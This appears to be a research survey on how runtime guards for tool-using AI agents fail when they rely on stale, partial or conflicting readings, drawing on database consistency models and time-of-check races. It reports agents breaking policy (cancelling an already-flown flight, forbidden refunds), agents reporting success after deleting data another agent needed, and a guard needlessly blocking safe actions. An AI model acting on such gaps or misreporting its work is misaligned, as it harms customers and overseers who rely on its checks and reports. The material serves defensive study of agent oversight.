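# Stale and partial state in runtime safety checks for tool-using AI agents

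## Runtime guards and the facts they depend on

An AI agent is a language model that can operate software tools. Given a request, the model picks a tool and writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments, such as an order number and an amount of money. The surrounding software runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that an agent affects the outside world only through its tool calls. Some calls only look up information, while others pay out money, delete records or change who has access to a system. A call's effect is the lasting change it makes, and the commit is the moment when the effect becomes lasting.

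Because some effects are hard to undo, developers often put a guard between the model and its tools. The guard is a program that allows, blocks or delays each proposed call. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes such guards as monitors that inspect an action before it runs and may also rewrite or escalate it. A guard checks a predicate, which is a condition on the state of the world that must be true before the action may run. For a refund, the predicate might be that nobody has refunded the order yet.

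An instruction in the model's prompt can express the same condition, but the model may not follow it. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran agents on τ²-bench (tau-squared-bench), a test in which a model serves simulated customers under a written company policy. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, both now old models, cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. In one failure, an airline agent cancels a flight that the passenger has already taken, because the rule against it was only in the prompt. They also found that explicit rules in code could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. The logic of these checks is simple, but even a one-line test of whether a flight has departed needs a source for the flight's current status.

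### One refund, from first read to commit

An example from Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, slightly changed, shows where such facts come from. A customer complains about a faulty product, and an agent proposes a refund of 80 GBP. Five things must be true: the order has arrived, the item is defective, nobody has refunded it yet, 80 GBP fits within what remains of an allowance, and the agent still has authority to issue refunds. In the original the agent has its own limit of 100 GBP. Here several agents draw on one allowance with 100 GBP left in it, so that one agent's refund can use up the money another was counting on. Writing A for the amount left, the predicate is

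$$\text{delivered} \wedge \text{defective} \wedge \neg\,\text{refunded} \wedge (80 \le A) \wedge \text{authorised}.$$

These facts are spread across several systems. The order database records the delivery and the defect, the payment processor records refunds, and a policy service keeps the allowance and the list of agents authorized to pay. The authoritative state of each fact is whatever its owning system holds at that moment. An agent or guard has a reading, which is a value together with the source and time it came from.

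In one plausible run, with invented times, the agent looks up the order at 10:00:00 and finds it marked "delivered" and "defective". At 10:00:05 it queries the payment processor, which lists no refund, and at 10:00:10 the policy service returns an allowance of 100 GBP and a valid authorisation. The agent proposes the refund. Company rules require a manager's approval, and the manager is in a meeting until 10:25. Once the approval arrives, the guard does its own reads, one system after another, evaluates the predicate and allows the call. The payment processor commits the refund at 10:25:04.

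| Fact | Owner | Agent's reading | Age at commit | Guard's reading | Age at commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered, defective | Order database | 10:00:00 | 25 min 4 s | 10:25:01 | 3 s |
| No refund yet | Payment processor | 10:00:05 | 24 min 59 s | 10:25:02 | 2 s |
| Allowance, authority | Policy service | 10:00:10 | 24 min 54 s | 10:25:03 | 1 s |

A guard that reused the agent's readings would rely on facts about 25 minutes old. Fresh reads reduce the age to seconds, but another worker can still issue the same refund during those seconds, which are called the check-use gap. The ages in the table are also minimums. If the payment processor returns data from a copy of its records that is ten seconds behind, the guard's reading is twelve seconds old at commit. Age matters more for some of the five facts than for others. A delivered order rarely becomes undelivered, but other agents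 may be drawing on the allowance while the guard runs its check.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) formally model an agent's observation at each decision separately from the environment's authoritative state, which is hidden from the agent and the program controlling it. They list ordinary reasons why the two differ: database copies lag behind, a response times out after the write has gone through, and other people and programs change the same records.

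### Guards that judge only the call

Many guards avoid the problem by judging only the text and arguments of a call, without reading outside state. Progent, for example, uses lists of rules over tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that matches no rule. In the main example from Shi and colleagues, an agent may send a Slack message only if the recipient is "alice". The agent learned that name from an earlier lookup, and a language model then wrote it into the policy. Even a guard of this kind can therefore depend on an earlier reading of outside state, stored in a rule as a constant.

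AgentSpec, a rule language from Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), has a similar structure. Each rule names a triggering event, a check and a response, and the check is a function of the user's request and the agent's recorded steps so far. One check looks for destructive commands, such as the Unix deletion command `rm`, in code the agent is about to run, and needs only the code itself. Another rule makes the agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. The recipient's name alone doesn't show whether they are family, so someone has to supply a list of relatives, and errors or omissions in that list can make the check wrong.

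Call-only guards are commercially available. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a layer that runs outside the agent's code, intercepts each call and evaluates it against rules written in the Cedar policy language. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, and only for refunds of less than $500. According to an AWS toolkit guide, the rule can use the caller's identity, the tool's name, the gateway and the arguments, which in this case are order 12345 and an amount of 450. If the agent sends that call twice, the rule gives the same result both times, because nothing in the request records the first payment. The caller's permissions can also be out of date, because they come from claims in a login token that describe what the caller could do when the token was issued.

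This is enough for a fixed cap on the amount, and the same call always gets the same verdict. For the refund's other conditions, the guard has to read outside state. ToolGuard, which *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses for comparison, does this through a chain of small checks, one per policy rule. The checks make read-only calls, such as `get_reservation_details`, that never appear in the agent's record. The guard and the agent may therefore have different data about the same reservation, and the log would not show the difference. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) also gives its guard the visible state before the action, along with the request, the call and the policy. In its main tests, every forbidden call uses a permitted tool, so the guard cannot detect a violation from the tool's name alone.

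### LeanGuard

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a guard that reads state and proved a theorem about it, so one can see exactly where the readings enter. They wrote it in Lean 4, a programming language that also supports computer-checked mathematical proofs.

When the model proposes a tool call, the host program intercepts it and treats it as untrusted data. An adapter, which is code specific to the business, takes a snapshot of the authoritative backend, checks the arguments and derives the facts that the policy needs. Each snapshot includes a revision, which is a digest of the backend state that the authorisation depends on. The guard also keeps a journal of earlier events. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a note planted in an order record claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect. The customer's confirmation must come through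 a trusted channel and can be used only once, for one exact proposal at one revision.

A policy combines permits, requirements and forbids. A permit marks a call as belonging to an authorised class, and without one the guard denies the call. A requirement adds an obligation that must also hold, and a forbid blocks a call outright, however broad the permit. For the refund, a permit would cover the refund tool, the five conditions would be requirements, and a forbid might rule out payments on an account under fraud investigation. Rules can also refer to the past, for example to demand that the agent read an order before changing it. The guard's decision under a policy P is

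$$D_P(c_t)=\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p\in\mathcal P} p(c_t)\ \wedge \bigwedge_{r\in\mathcal R} r(c_t)\ \wedge \bigwedge_{f\in\mathcal F} \neg f(c_t)\ \wedge\ \text{ErrorFree}_P(c_t).$$

The context c_t contains the proposed call a_t, the evidence o_t that the adapter derived from the backend, and the history H_t. The sets 𝒫, ℛ and ℱ hold the permits, requirements and forbids that apply. LeanGuard allows the call if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no forbid holds, and every relevant rule evaluates without error. The last condition prevents missing data from making a negated test true. If a payment record arrives without its refund field and the code treats "refunded" as false, then "not refunded" is true and the money is paid out. LeanGuard fails closed by treating the missing field as an error and denying the call.

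Sankar and colleagues also define the meaning of the policy language independently of the running code, in a temporal logic (a logic for statements about what held when). They prove that for every policy and context, if the guard returns "allow", the context satisfies the formula under that independent definition. Lean checks the proofs when someone builds the policy, so no proving happens during a call.

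The theorem covers c_t, which contains the evidence o_t, but the conditions that matter to the shop concern the authoritative state, s_t. To connect the two, Sankar and colleagues assume that the observations faithfully reflect the authoritative state and that every consequential call passes through the guard. If both assumptions hold, the agent cannot cause a change that the policy denies. But the guard takes its snapshot, decides, records the call in its journal and only then lets the tool run, so either assumption could fail along the way. The journal entry stops the agent from repeating a single-use call before the first has finished, but it doesn't stop a colleague at the shop from issuing the same refund on the payment processor's website.

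### What LeanGuard prevented, and at what cost

The main test used 278 τ²-bench tasks from retail, airline and telecom customer service, and five Qwen models with between 0.8 and 27 billion parameters. The policies contained 45 rules for 43 tools. Without the guard, at least 33 calls that the policy forbids went through and changed something, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With the guard, no forbidden call ran. Of the 33 calls, 17 broke a rule about the order of events, such as acting before identifying the customer, 14 broke a condition on the current state, and 3 broke a prohibition; one call fell into two of these categories. The count is a minimum because replaying the logs cannot establish whether a customer had consented.

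As Sankar and colleagues make clear, that zero holds by construction, since the guard releases only calls that its policy admits and the same policy defines a violation. The comparison with Progent is more informative. In the same test, forbidden calls took effect in 36 runs under Progent, with a Qwen model writing its policies, and in 28 runs with no guard, a difference well within chance (p = 0.31). Of the 41 calls involved, 23 broke an ordering rule and 13 a condition on state. LeanGuard's own rules determined what counted as a violation, which favours LeanGuard, but these are the failures one would expect from rules that cover only names and arguments.

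The guard lowers the share of tasks completed. Sankar and colleagues tested it with a bare denial, which reports only that the call did not run, and with feedback, which names the failed rule and adds a hint.

| Task success | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Retail | 73.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Airline | 68.8% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
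| Telecom | 73.3% | 73.0% | 75.8% |

The overall drop is statistically significant with a bare denial (p = 0.007) but not with feedback (p = 0.21). The second result doesn't show that the guard leaves task success unchanged. Retail success fell by about eight points with or without feedback, and when the researchers ran one of the models four times on the benchmark's official test tasks, it fell from 86.9% to 75.0% even with feedback. One retail rule, which lets the agent modify an order only once, is stricter than the benchmark's own policy and was involved in 158 stopped calls. Some of the lost tasks may therefore be due to needless blocks, where the guard refused a safe action. On another benchmark, DTap, the guard had no permission to approve writes, and success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

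These tests also made the assumption of faithful observations easy to meet for most facts, because the adapter read the live benchmark database. The exception was consent, where a separate model call replaced the confirmation screen. An audit found that this call had produced some incorrect confirmations, including an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. The theorem does not cover such cases, in which the guard can apply its rules correctly to false evidence.

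### Stale, partial and conflicting readings

Other guards depend on the same assumption. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that evaluates rules in the database language Datalog. Whoever installs the system must ensure that the facts reaching the policy faithfully describe the relevant events and their dependencies. *AgentPolicyForge* assumes that the attacker can write any request but cannot alter the state the guard receives. *What Can Be Enforced?* offers some of its guarantees relative to fixed "oracle" predicates, whose answers the theory takes as given.

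In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write the assumption into the specification, using contracts that each pair an assumption about the environment with a guarantee about the agent. In their refund example, the policy service must supply valid authorisation information, and the agent must then refund only within the authorised limit. The monitor can distinguish a broken assumption from a broken guarantee, which helps when the record of calls shows that the assumption was broken. If the policy service returns an hour-old allowance, the record doesn't show that it is out of date, because the answer is well formed and plausible.

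The assumption can fail in three ways. A stale reading no longer matches the authoritative state. The payment processor listed no refund at 10:00:05, but a colleague issued one at 10:10, and the agent's reading has been wrong since then. Acting on it produces an unsafe write, an effect that commits although its predicate is false. But a stale reading need not change the verdict. Lyu and colleagues give the case of a limit that falls from 100 to 90 GBP after the agent has read it, where 80 GBP still fits even though the reading is out of date. It would not fit if the limit had fallen to 50 GBP. A stale reading can also block a safe action, as when someone tops up an exhausted allowance and the guard, still using the old figure, blocks a refund that would have been safe.

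A partial reading leaves out some of the facts the predicate needs. The order database may return the delivery date without the defect report, or the payment processor may return only the first page of transactions when the earlier refund is on page two. Such a response can look like a success. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem with a mode in which the tool call succeeds but the result has missing fields or breaks off in the middle. A guard can detect a missing field if it expects that field, but a missing second page is harder to detect because a list without a refund on it looks the same whether it is complete or cut short.

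Conflicting readings come from two sources and cannot both be true. Suppose the order database also keeps a "refunded" flag, copied from the payment processor every few minutes. The flag is still "no" while the processor shows 80 GBP paid out. A guard that reads only the order database finds no conflict and allows a second refund. Reading both sources would expose the conflict, though the guard would still have to determine which value is correct.

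## What database consistency models promise a guard

In the last example, the shop's order database copied a "refunded" flag from the payment processor. Most large databases also keep copies of their own records, and a guard that queries the payment processor may get its answer from any of these copies. The database's consistency model, the set of rules for what a read may return after earlier writes, determines how out of date that answer can be.

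### Why copies fall behind

*Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* (Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2012) gives two reasons for keeping copies of data, called replicas. The data stays available when a machine fails, and several machines can share the reads. But if every write had to wait until all replicas had stored it, it would take as long as the slowest replica. At Amazon, an extra 100 milliseconds of delay cut sales by 1%. Many databases therefore confirm a write once one or two replicas have stored it, and send it to the others in the background.

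*Existential Consistency* (Lu, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2015) describes Facebook's store for its social graph, which holds posts, users and the links between them. Each geographic region has a full copy of the database with two layers of caches in front of it, and each record has its master copy in one region. A write travels through the writer's own caches to the master and back, updating each cache on the return trip. The other regions receive the write later, and their caches get a message to discard the old value only after it arrives. Until then, those caches keep returning the old value, and the nearest cache answers most reads. If the payment processor worked this way, a colleague in Manchester could issue a refund, and a guard running in Singapore could look up the order a moment later and find no refund.

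### What one read proves

Suppose that the colleague's refund commits at 10:24:50, and that the guard reads the processor's refund records at 10:25:02, twelve seconds later.

Linearizability is the strongest model for operations on single records. Each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its request and its response, and if one operation finishes before another begins, the later one reflects its result. The guard's read must therefore show the colleague's refund. If it shows none, no refund had finished committing when the read began. The guard can still reach a wrong verdict, because a refund can be issued at 10:25:03, after the read but before the payment at 10:25:04.

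Under causal consistency, if a person makes one write after making or seeing another, no reader can see the later write without the earlier one. Lu and colleagues give the example of a comment thread in which Bob replies to Alice. Without this guarantee, Charlie may see Bob's reply before Alice's comment. In the refund case, the colleague might issue the refund and then add a note about it in the same database. A guard that sees the note must also see the refund. But both writes may still be on their way to the guard's replica, and a guard that sees neither may allow a second refund. The guarantee applies only within one database. If the note is in the order database and the refund is in the payment processor, the guard may see the note without the refund.

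Session guarantees cover the operations of a single client. Read-your-writes guarantees that a client's reads always reflect its own earlier writes. Monotonic reads guarantees that a client that has read one version of a record never gets an older one. Once the guard has read the refund, its later reads will also include it, but its first read may miss the refund because the colleague wrote it in a different session.

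The guard can even miss a refund that its own agent made. Microsoft's *Manage consistency levels in Azure Cosmos DB* describes session consistency as the database's default. Each write returns a session token, and the client library attaches the latest token to later reads so that they return data at least as recent as that write. A guard that runs as a separate program has its own client, so it lacks the agent's token unless a developer arranges to pass it on. Without the token, the guard can read old data for a while. If the agent issues a refund, loses track of it and proposes it again, the guard may then allow a second payment. Passing on the token prevents this, except when the agent is retrying because the first call timed out, since the agent never received the response containing the token.

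Bounded staleness limits the delay. In Cosmos DB, the operator can set the limit between regions as a number of versions or a length of time, whichever is reached first. With a limit of five seconds, the guard's read at 10:25:02 must show every refund that committed before 10:24:57, including the colleague's, but it may miss one from 10:25:00. With a limit of five minutes, it may miss the colleague's as well.

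Eventual consistency requires only that replicas agree at some point after they have received the same writes, and it sets no deadline. A single read therefore shows the guard only that the record had the returned value at some time. The colleague's refund may still be missing after twelve seconds or twelve minutes, and it may appear in one read but be missing from the next.

One database can offer several of these models and let the client choose. In Cosmos DB, the older setting lets a client weaken the account's default consistency but not strengthen it, so a guard could not request a stronger read than the rest of the application. A newer feature, still in preview, also allows stronger reads. Despite its name, the "latest committed" option returns the newest data only from the guard's own region, with no limit on how far that region is behind the others. A linearizable read across all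 regions requires "global strong", which Microsoft recommends for financial transactions.

### Quorum reads and the odds of missing a write

Some databases let the client choose how many replicas take part in each operation. Let N be the number of replicas, W the number that must confirm a write, and R the number that must answer a read. If

$$R + W > N,$$

every group of R replicas shares at least one member with every group of W. Take three replicas, A, B and C, with W = 2 and R = 2. The colleague's refund is on A and B when it commits. If the guard reads B and C, B returns the refund, and its version number shows that it is newer than C's record. With R = W = 1, the refund might be only on A while the guard reads only C.

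Bailis and colleagues start with a simple case in which the database picks replicas at random and a write never spreads beyond its first W replicas. The probability that a read misses the latest write is then

$$p = \binom{N-W}{R} \Big/ \binom{N}{R}.$$

The numerator counts the groups of R replicas that can be drawn entirely from the N − W replicas without the write, and the denominator counts all groups of R. For N = 3 and R = W = 1, p is 2/3. Reading two replicas lowers p to 1/3, and also requiring two replicas to confirm the write lowers it to zero. The risk of reading stale data grows with the number of records a predicate needs. If it needs three records and each read independently has a 1/3 chance of being stale, all three are fresh only about 30% of the time.

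Even when R + W exceeds N, a read is guaranteed to overlap only with writes that have finished. A refund still in progress may have reached only replica A. A guard that reads A and B sees the refund, but if it then reads B and C, the refund is missing. Such quorum reads are therefore weaker than linearizable reads unless the database does extra work, such as updating the out-of-date replicas before it answers.

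For writes that have finished, the formula is usually too pessimistic. Databases such as Cassandra send each write to all N replicas but wait for only W confirmations, so the remaining replicas normally catch up within milliseconds. A read is stale only if the first R replicas to respond all received it before the write. Bailis and colleagues' approach, probabilistically bounded staleness, gives the probability that a read is fresh a certain time after a write commits. They ran simulations using response times from production systems at LinkedIn and at Yammer, a social network for companies, and added a model of replicas in different regions. These are their results for N = 3 and R = W = 1.

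| System | Fresh reads immediately after commit | Wait until 99.9% of reads are fresh |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 97.4% | 1.85 ms |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 43.9% | 45.5 ms |
| Yammer | 89.3% | 1,364 ms |
| Replicas in different regions (model) | 33% | 113 ms |

Right after a write, Yammer's reads are more likely to be current than those from LinkedIn's spinning disks, but they take about thirty times as long to reach a 99.9% chance of being current, because a small share of Yammer's writes were very slow. Reading two replicas instead of one cuts that wait from 1,364 to 202 ms. Operators accept some staleness in exchange for lower latency. With two-replica reads, a read and a write together took 43 ms at the 99.9th percentile, compared with 230 ms for the fastest setting that guaranteed reads and writes would share a replica.

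The production systems supplied only response times, and nobody counted stale reads in those systems. In a separate test on three Cassandra servers, the predictions were off by about 0.3 percentage points on average. The simulation assumes no crashed machines or broken network links. Under those conditions, a guard would almost certainly see a refund made twelve seconds earlier in any of the four systems. It is more likely to miss one made a few milliseconds earlier. Refunds can come that close together when two agents pick up the same complaint or when one agent retries immediately after an error. Operators can sometimes look up the odds for a particular database. Azure, for example, displays an estimate of this kind as a live metric for Cosmos DB.

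### Stale reads measured at Facebook

Over twelve days in August 2015, Lu and colleagues logged requests for one in every million objects in Facebook's production store, more than 2.7 billion requests in all, and looked for reads whose results no linearizable system could have returned. They found 3,628 among 937 million reads of objects such as posts and users (0.00039%), and 12,731 among 1.8 billion reads of links between objects, such as likes (0.00070%). Most of these reads were stale, having missed a recent write. In the others, readers disagreed about the order of writes made at the same time. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the researchers added 35 ms to both ends of each request to allow for differences between the servers' clocks. Without that allowance, the rate for posts and users is 0.00066%.

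These rates are low mostly because of how people use Facebook. Only one in 450 operations on posts and users was a write, and about three quarters of the objects in the sample had no writes during the measurements. Among objects that people both read and wrote, the rates were about four times as high, at 0.00151% for posts and users and 0.00305% for links. Likes accounted for about 60% of the anomalies among links, because people add and view them constantly. Facebook also usually sends a user's reads and writes to the same group of caches, so people rarely miss their own changes. Of the 3,399 stale reads of posts and users, only 519 missed a write made through the same group.

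Facebook's average is a poor estimate of how often a refund guard would be wrong, because the guard reads a record when someone is about to change it, and the dangerous cases are those in which several workers handle the same order at once. The figures for likes suggest that the guard's rate would be higher. In *Consistency across Read-Optimized Online Stores at Facebook*, Shi, Pruett and colleagues describe a system that provides eventual consistency as a baseline but lets applications request the latest data when they need it. A guard could do so just before an irreversible action and use ordinary reads otherwise.

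### Predicates over several records

Linearizability is a promise about each record separately. A predicate that combines records can come out wrong even if every read is perfectly fresh. Suppose the shop splits its refund allowance into two accounts, with 50 GBP for returns and 20 GBP for goodwill payments, and an agent may draw on both. For a refund of 80 GBP the predicate is

$$80 \le A_{\text{returns}} + A_{\text{goodwill}}.$$

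The total is 70 GBP, so the guard should block the refund. But while the guard is reading, a manager moves 30 GBP from returns to goodwill.

| Step | Returns | Goodwill | True total | Guard's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard reads the returns account | 50 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Manager moves 30 GBP | 20 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Guard reads the goodwill account | 20 | 50 | 70 | 50 + 50 = 100 |

The guard calculates a total of 100 GBP and allows the refund, although the accounts never held more than 70 GBP combined. If it had read the goodwill account first, it would have calculated 20 + 20 = 40 GBP and needlessly blocked a refund of 60 GBP.

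Databases handle this through transactions, groups of reads and writes that they treat as one unit. An isolation level determines how much transactions running at the same time can affect each other.

Under read committed, a transaction never reads another transaction's uncommitted writes. If the manager begins the transfer and then cancels it, the guard never reads the cancelled amounts. Separate queries may still read data from different moments, so the guard could get the false total of 100 GBP if it reads each account while that account holds 50 GBP. In the PostgreSQL database, each query reads data from a single moment, so the guard could avoid the error by adding up both accounts in one query.

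Snapshot isolation extends this to the whole transaction, so all its reads come from one snapshot of the committed data, usually taken when the transaction starts. The guard now gets 50 + 20 or 20 + 50, and both add up to 70. If two overlapping transactions try to change the same record, only one can commit. But the snapshot can become outdated. If the accounts hold 100 GBP when the guard's transaction starts and another agent spends 30 GBP a moment later, the guard still reads 100 GBP and allows the 80 GBP refund. Snapshot isolation also permits an error called write skew, in which two transactions each check a shared condition and then change different records.

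Under serializability, the outcome must be the same as if the transactions had run one at a time in some order. This rules out both the false total and write skew. But the order need not match real time, so the database may place a read-only transaction at 10:25 before a refund from 10:10. The guard then reads a consistent state of the shop from 10:09 and approves a second refund. Strict serializability prevents this by also requiring that if one transaction finishes before another starts, it comes first in the order. This extends the guarantee of linearizability from single operations to whole transactions.

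An isolation level applies only within the database that enforces it. The guard in the refund example reads three separate systems, and no common snapshot covers all three.

### When the current state hides the past

Some predicates depend on past events, such as LeanGuard's rule that an agent may modify an order only once. In *Reasoning about modern datacenter infrastructures using partial histories*, Sun, Suresh and colleagues (2021) distinguish a system's state S from its history H, the sequence of all changes made to it. A program outside the database has its own view, S′ and H′, where H′ is a partial history containing some of the changes in H in their original order. A program cannot reconstruct the history from occasional reads of the state. Suppose a refund goes out on Monday and the bank returns the money on Tuesday because the customer has closed the account. The order's balance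 is now the same as if no refund had been issued. A guard that reads only the balance can tell that the customer has not kept any money, but not whether someone has already tried to issue a refund.

Sun and colleagues take their main example from Kubernetes, which runs software on large groups of machines. Kubernetes keeps its official state in a strongly consistent database, etcd. The programs that act on this state reach it through several servers, which keep their own copies, and many of the programs copy it again from those servers. In one serious bug, Kubernetes moves a pod, a unit of running software, from one machine to another, but one server has network trouble and misses the change. The original machine then restarts, gets its list of pods from that server and starts the pod again. Two pods with the same name are now running, which Kubernetes is supposed to prevent.

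The machine had already stopped the pod, but after restarting it acted on a state from before the stop. Sun and colleagues call this time travel, and monotonic reads would have prevented it. Similarly, if a guard restarts, loses its session and connects to a replica that is further behind, it may no longer see a refund it saw a minute ago.

Reading from the central database each time would avoid many such bugs but slow the system down. The developers of HBase, another distributed database, fixed a stale-read bug by forcing a refresh before every atomic operation, and someone soon reported that the fix had hurt performance.

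### How Sieve tests programs that act on bad readings

*Automatic Reliability Testing for Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo et al., 2022) presents Sieve, a tool that tests what Kubernetes controllers do when their view of the state is wrong. A controller compares the current state with a desired state and changes the first to match the second. Like a guard, it decides from readings whether an action is appropriate, and some of its actions delete data. Sieve first runs a controller normally and records how the state changes. It then repeats the run while delaying or hiding updates or crashing the controller at a chosen moment, and compares the results. Sieve found 46 new bugs in ten popular controllers. Developers had confirmed 35 of them and fixed 22 when the study appeared.

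| What went wrong with the view | Example | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Stale state: the controller saw an earlier state again | After seeing an old deletion mark, a MongoDB controller deleted a new database cluster with the same name | 19 |
| Unobserved state: a change came and went unseen | A Cassandra controller missed a brief deletion mark and never removed the storage | 7 |
| Intermediate state: a crash left the work half done | A RabbitMQ controller crashed between the two steps of enlarging a disk and never finished | 11 |
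| Other bugs that came to light during the tests | A controller relied on the order of a list that can change | 9 |

Twelve of the bugs could take an application offline, and eight could lose data. Some needed very precise timing. For example, one appeared only if the controller crashed within a window of about 0.7 ms in a test that took over seven minutes. The counts therefore show which mistakes exist in mature software, but not how often they cause trouble in practice.

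Fresher reads would help with the stale-state bugs. In the MongoDB case, checking the cluster's unique identifier would also have been enough, because the new cluster has the same name as the old one but a different identifier. The remedy for unobserved changes is to decide from the state that remains. The Cassandra controller could have detected storage with no pod attached, whether or not it had observed the deletion mark.

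Intermediate states are a problem even if every read is fresh. The RabbitMQ controller had recorded the new disk size in one field and crashed before it could update the field that triggers the resizing. After restarting, it read the first field correctly and treated the resize as done. Similarly, a refund program might mark an order "refunded" and crash before sending the money. The guard would then read the latest record from the system that owns it and block a refund the customer is still owed.

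Testing can miss such errors, but some controllers can now be formally verified, which is a stronger check. Sun (2025) reports that the first Kubernetes controllers with formally verified code, built with a framework called Anvil, match the features of existing controllers and perform about as well.

### The agent's own copies

An AI agent adds more copies. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) divide the state of a group of agents into three parts. Each agent's local state includes its private files and its context, the text the model works from. The orchestrator, the program that assigns tasks, keeps the plan and the status of each task. External state is in databases, code repositories and web services, where other people and programs can also change it.

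The three parts offer different guarantees. An external database may follow any of the models above. The orchestrator can log and restore its own records. The agent's context has no consistency model. If the agent reads an allowance of 100 GBP at 10:00:10, that figure stays in the text even after the policy service changes it, because no message clears it the way an invalidation message clears an old value from a cache. A guard that takes the figure from the agent can therefore use an outdated allowance even if the policy service provides linearizable reads.

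Mraz and colleagues observed the effects in programming tasks done by Claude models. In one task, several agents removed an outdated option from Django, a framework for building websites. One agent deleted data that another agent's code still used. The agents had worked in the planned order and each reported success, so the mistake appeared only when the final tests failed. Running agents in parallel in the planned order took about 40% less time than running them one after another, but it caused such errors. After the planner added the missing dependencies, the parallel run succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one.

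For a guard, the safest source is a strong read from the system that owns the fact, but the fact can still change after the read. In their formal model, Lyu and colleagues call the result of a check a "point-in-time property". It still holds at commit only for facts that the target system rechecks in the same atomic step as the effect. Suppose the guard makes a linearizable read of the allowance at 10:25:03 and finds 100 GBP. Half a second later, another agent spends 50 GBP. When the payment processor commits the 80 GBP refund at 10:25:04, only 50 GBP is left, so the refund is an unsafe write even though the guard's reading was correct when it was made.

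## Races between the check and the action

Programmers call the mistake in the last example a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) error. A program checks a condition, something else makes the condition false, and the program then acts on the outdated result. Two research projects on secure operating systems described such timing flaws in the 1970s. The best-known case involves how Unix programs open files.

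### The Unix file check

Some Unix programs run with the administrator's rights even when an ordinary user starts them. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes such a program saving data to a file that the user names. Because the program can write to any file on the machine, it should first check whether the user has permission to write to this one. It does this by passing the file's name to the Unix call `access`. If the answer is yes, the program passes the same name to another call, `open`, and starts writing.

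A file name is a path through a tree of directories, and Unix follows that path again for each call. If somebody changes where the path leads between the two calls, the `access` check passes for the user's own file, but `open` opens a different one, such as the system's password file. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

According to Bishop and Dilger, an attacker can exploit such a flaw only if the program leaves an interval between a check and an action that depends on it, and an untrusted person can change the relevant facts during that interval. The facts can change either because a file's name comes to refer to a different file or because the file itself changes. The interval does no harm if the file is in a directory that only trusted users can alter.

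Unix has a remedy for the first kind of change. When a program opens a file, it receives a file descriptor, a number tied directly to that file. Nobody can redirect a descriptor, so a program that checks and writes through the same one is certain to write to the file it checked. The file's contents can still change between the check and the write.

Bishop and Dilger also wrote a tool that searches source code for pairs of calls that use the same file name. It flagged 24 possible intervals in the mail program sendmail. A person then had to work out whether anyone could interfere during each one, because that depends on how the administrator has set up the machine. Similarly, you can't tell which gaps in a refund guard are dangerous from its code alone, because that depends on who else can issue refunds or spend the allowance.

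### The same error in agents

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the error for agents that operate a web browser. Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent observes it, and s_u the state when the agent's action reaches the page. Bind(a, s) is the concrete element or value that action a refers to in state s. A TOCTOU vulnerability occurs when

$$s_c \neq s_u \ \wedge\ \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_c)\neq \mathrm{Bind}(a,s_u).$$

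The agent chooses an action for one state, but the action runs in another, where it has a different effect. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement can appear over a link a moment after the page has loaded, so an agent that has already decided to click at that spot clicks the advertisement instead. The second half of the formula excludes harmless changes. If only the background colour changes, the two states differ but the click still reaches the same link.

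A guard that checks a refund makes an error when its predicate P is true in the state at the check, s_c, but false in the state when the refund is issued, s_u. An order number works much like a file descriptor, because it refers to the same order at both times. This stable identifier keeps the refund from ending up on another customer's order, but the guard still has to deal with changes to the order itself, such as a colleague refunding it in the meantime.

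### Why agents leave longer gaps

In the Unix case, the check and the action are two consecutive calls in one program, and the computer usually runs them without interruption. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, tried to exploit the gap between the two calls on a machine with a single 500 MHz processor. Even after careful tuning, they succeeded only 14 times in a million attempts.

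In an agent, a language model runs between the check and the action. It has to read the result of the first call, decide what to do and write the next call. According to Jiang and colleagues, a single reasoning step of a browser agent takes 5 to 15 seconds. If the guard is also a language model, its reasoning adds to the delay.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies guards of that kind in systems that continually adjust themselves, such as a wireless sensor network. It measures the age of an approval from the observation rather than from the guard's verdict, because the facts start to age once they are observed. If the whole process takes 2 seconds and the system adjusts every 0.25 seconds, the approved action arrives eight adjustments late. The same reasoning applies to any approver that takes time, including a person.

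Human approval usually causes the longest delays. The manager in the refund example took 25 minutes, and an approver in another time zone might not answer until the next day. The approval can also lapse or change, which a later section covers. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers and found the same design flaw in several branches of the field: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". Only two of the papers are mainly about TOCTOU errors.

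### The odds of a change during the gap

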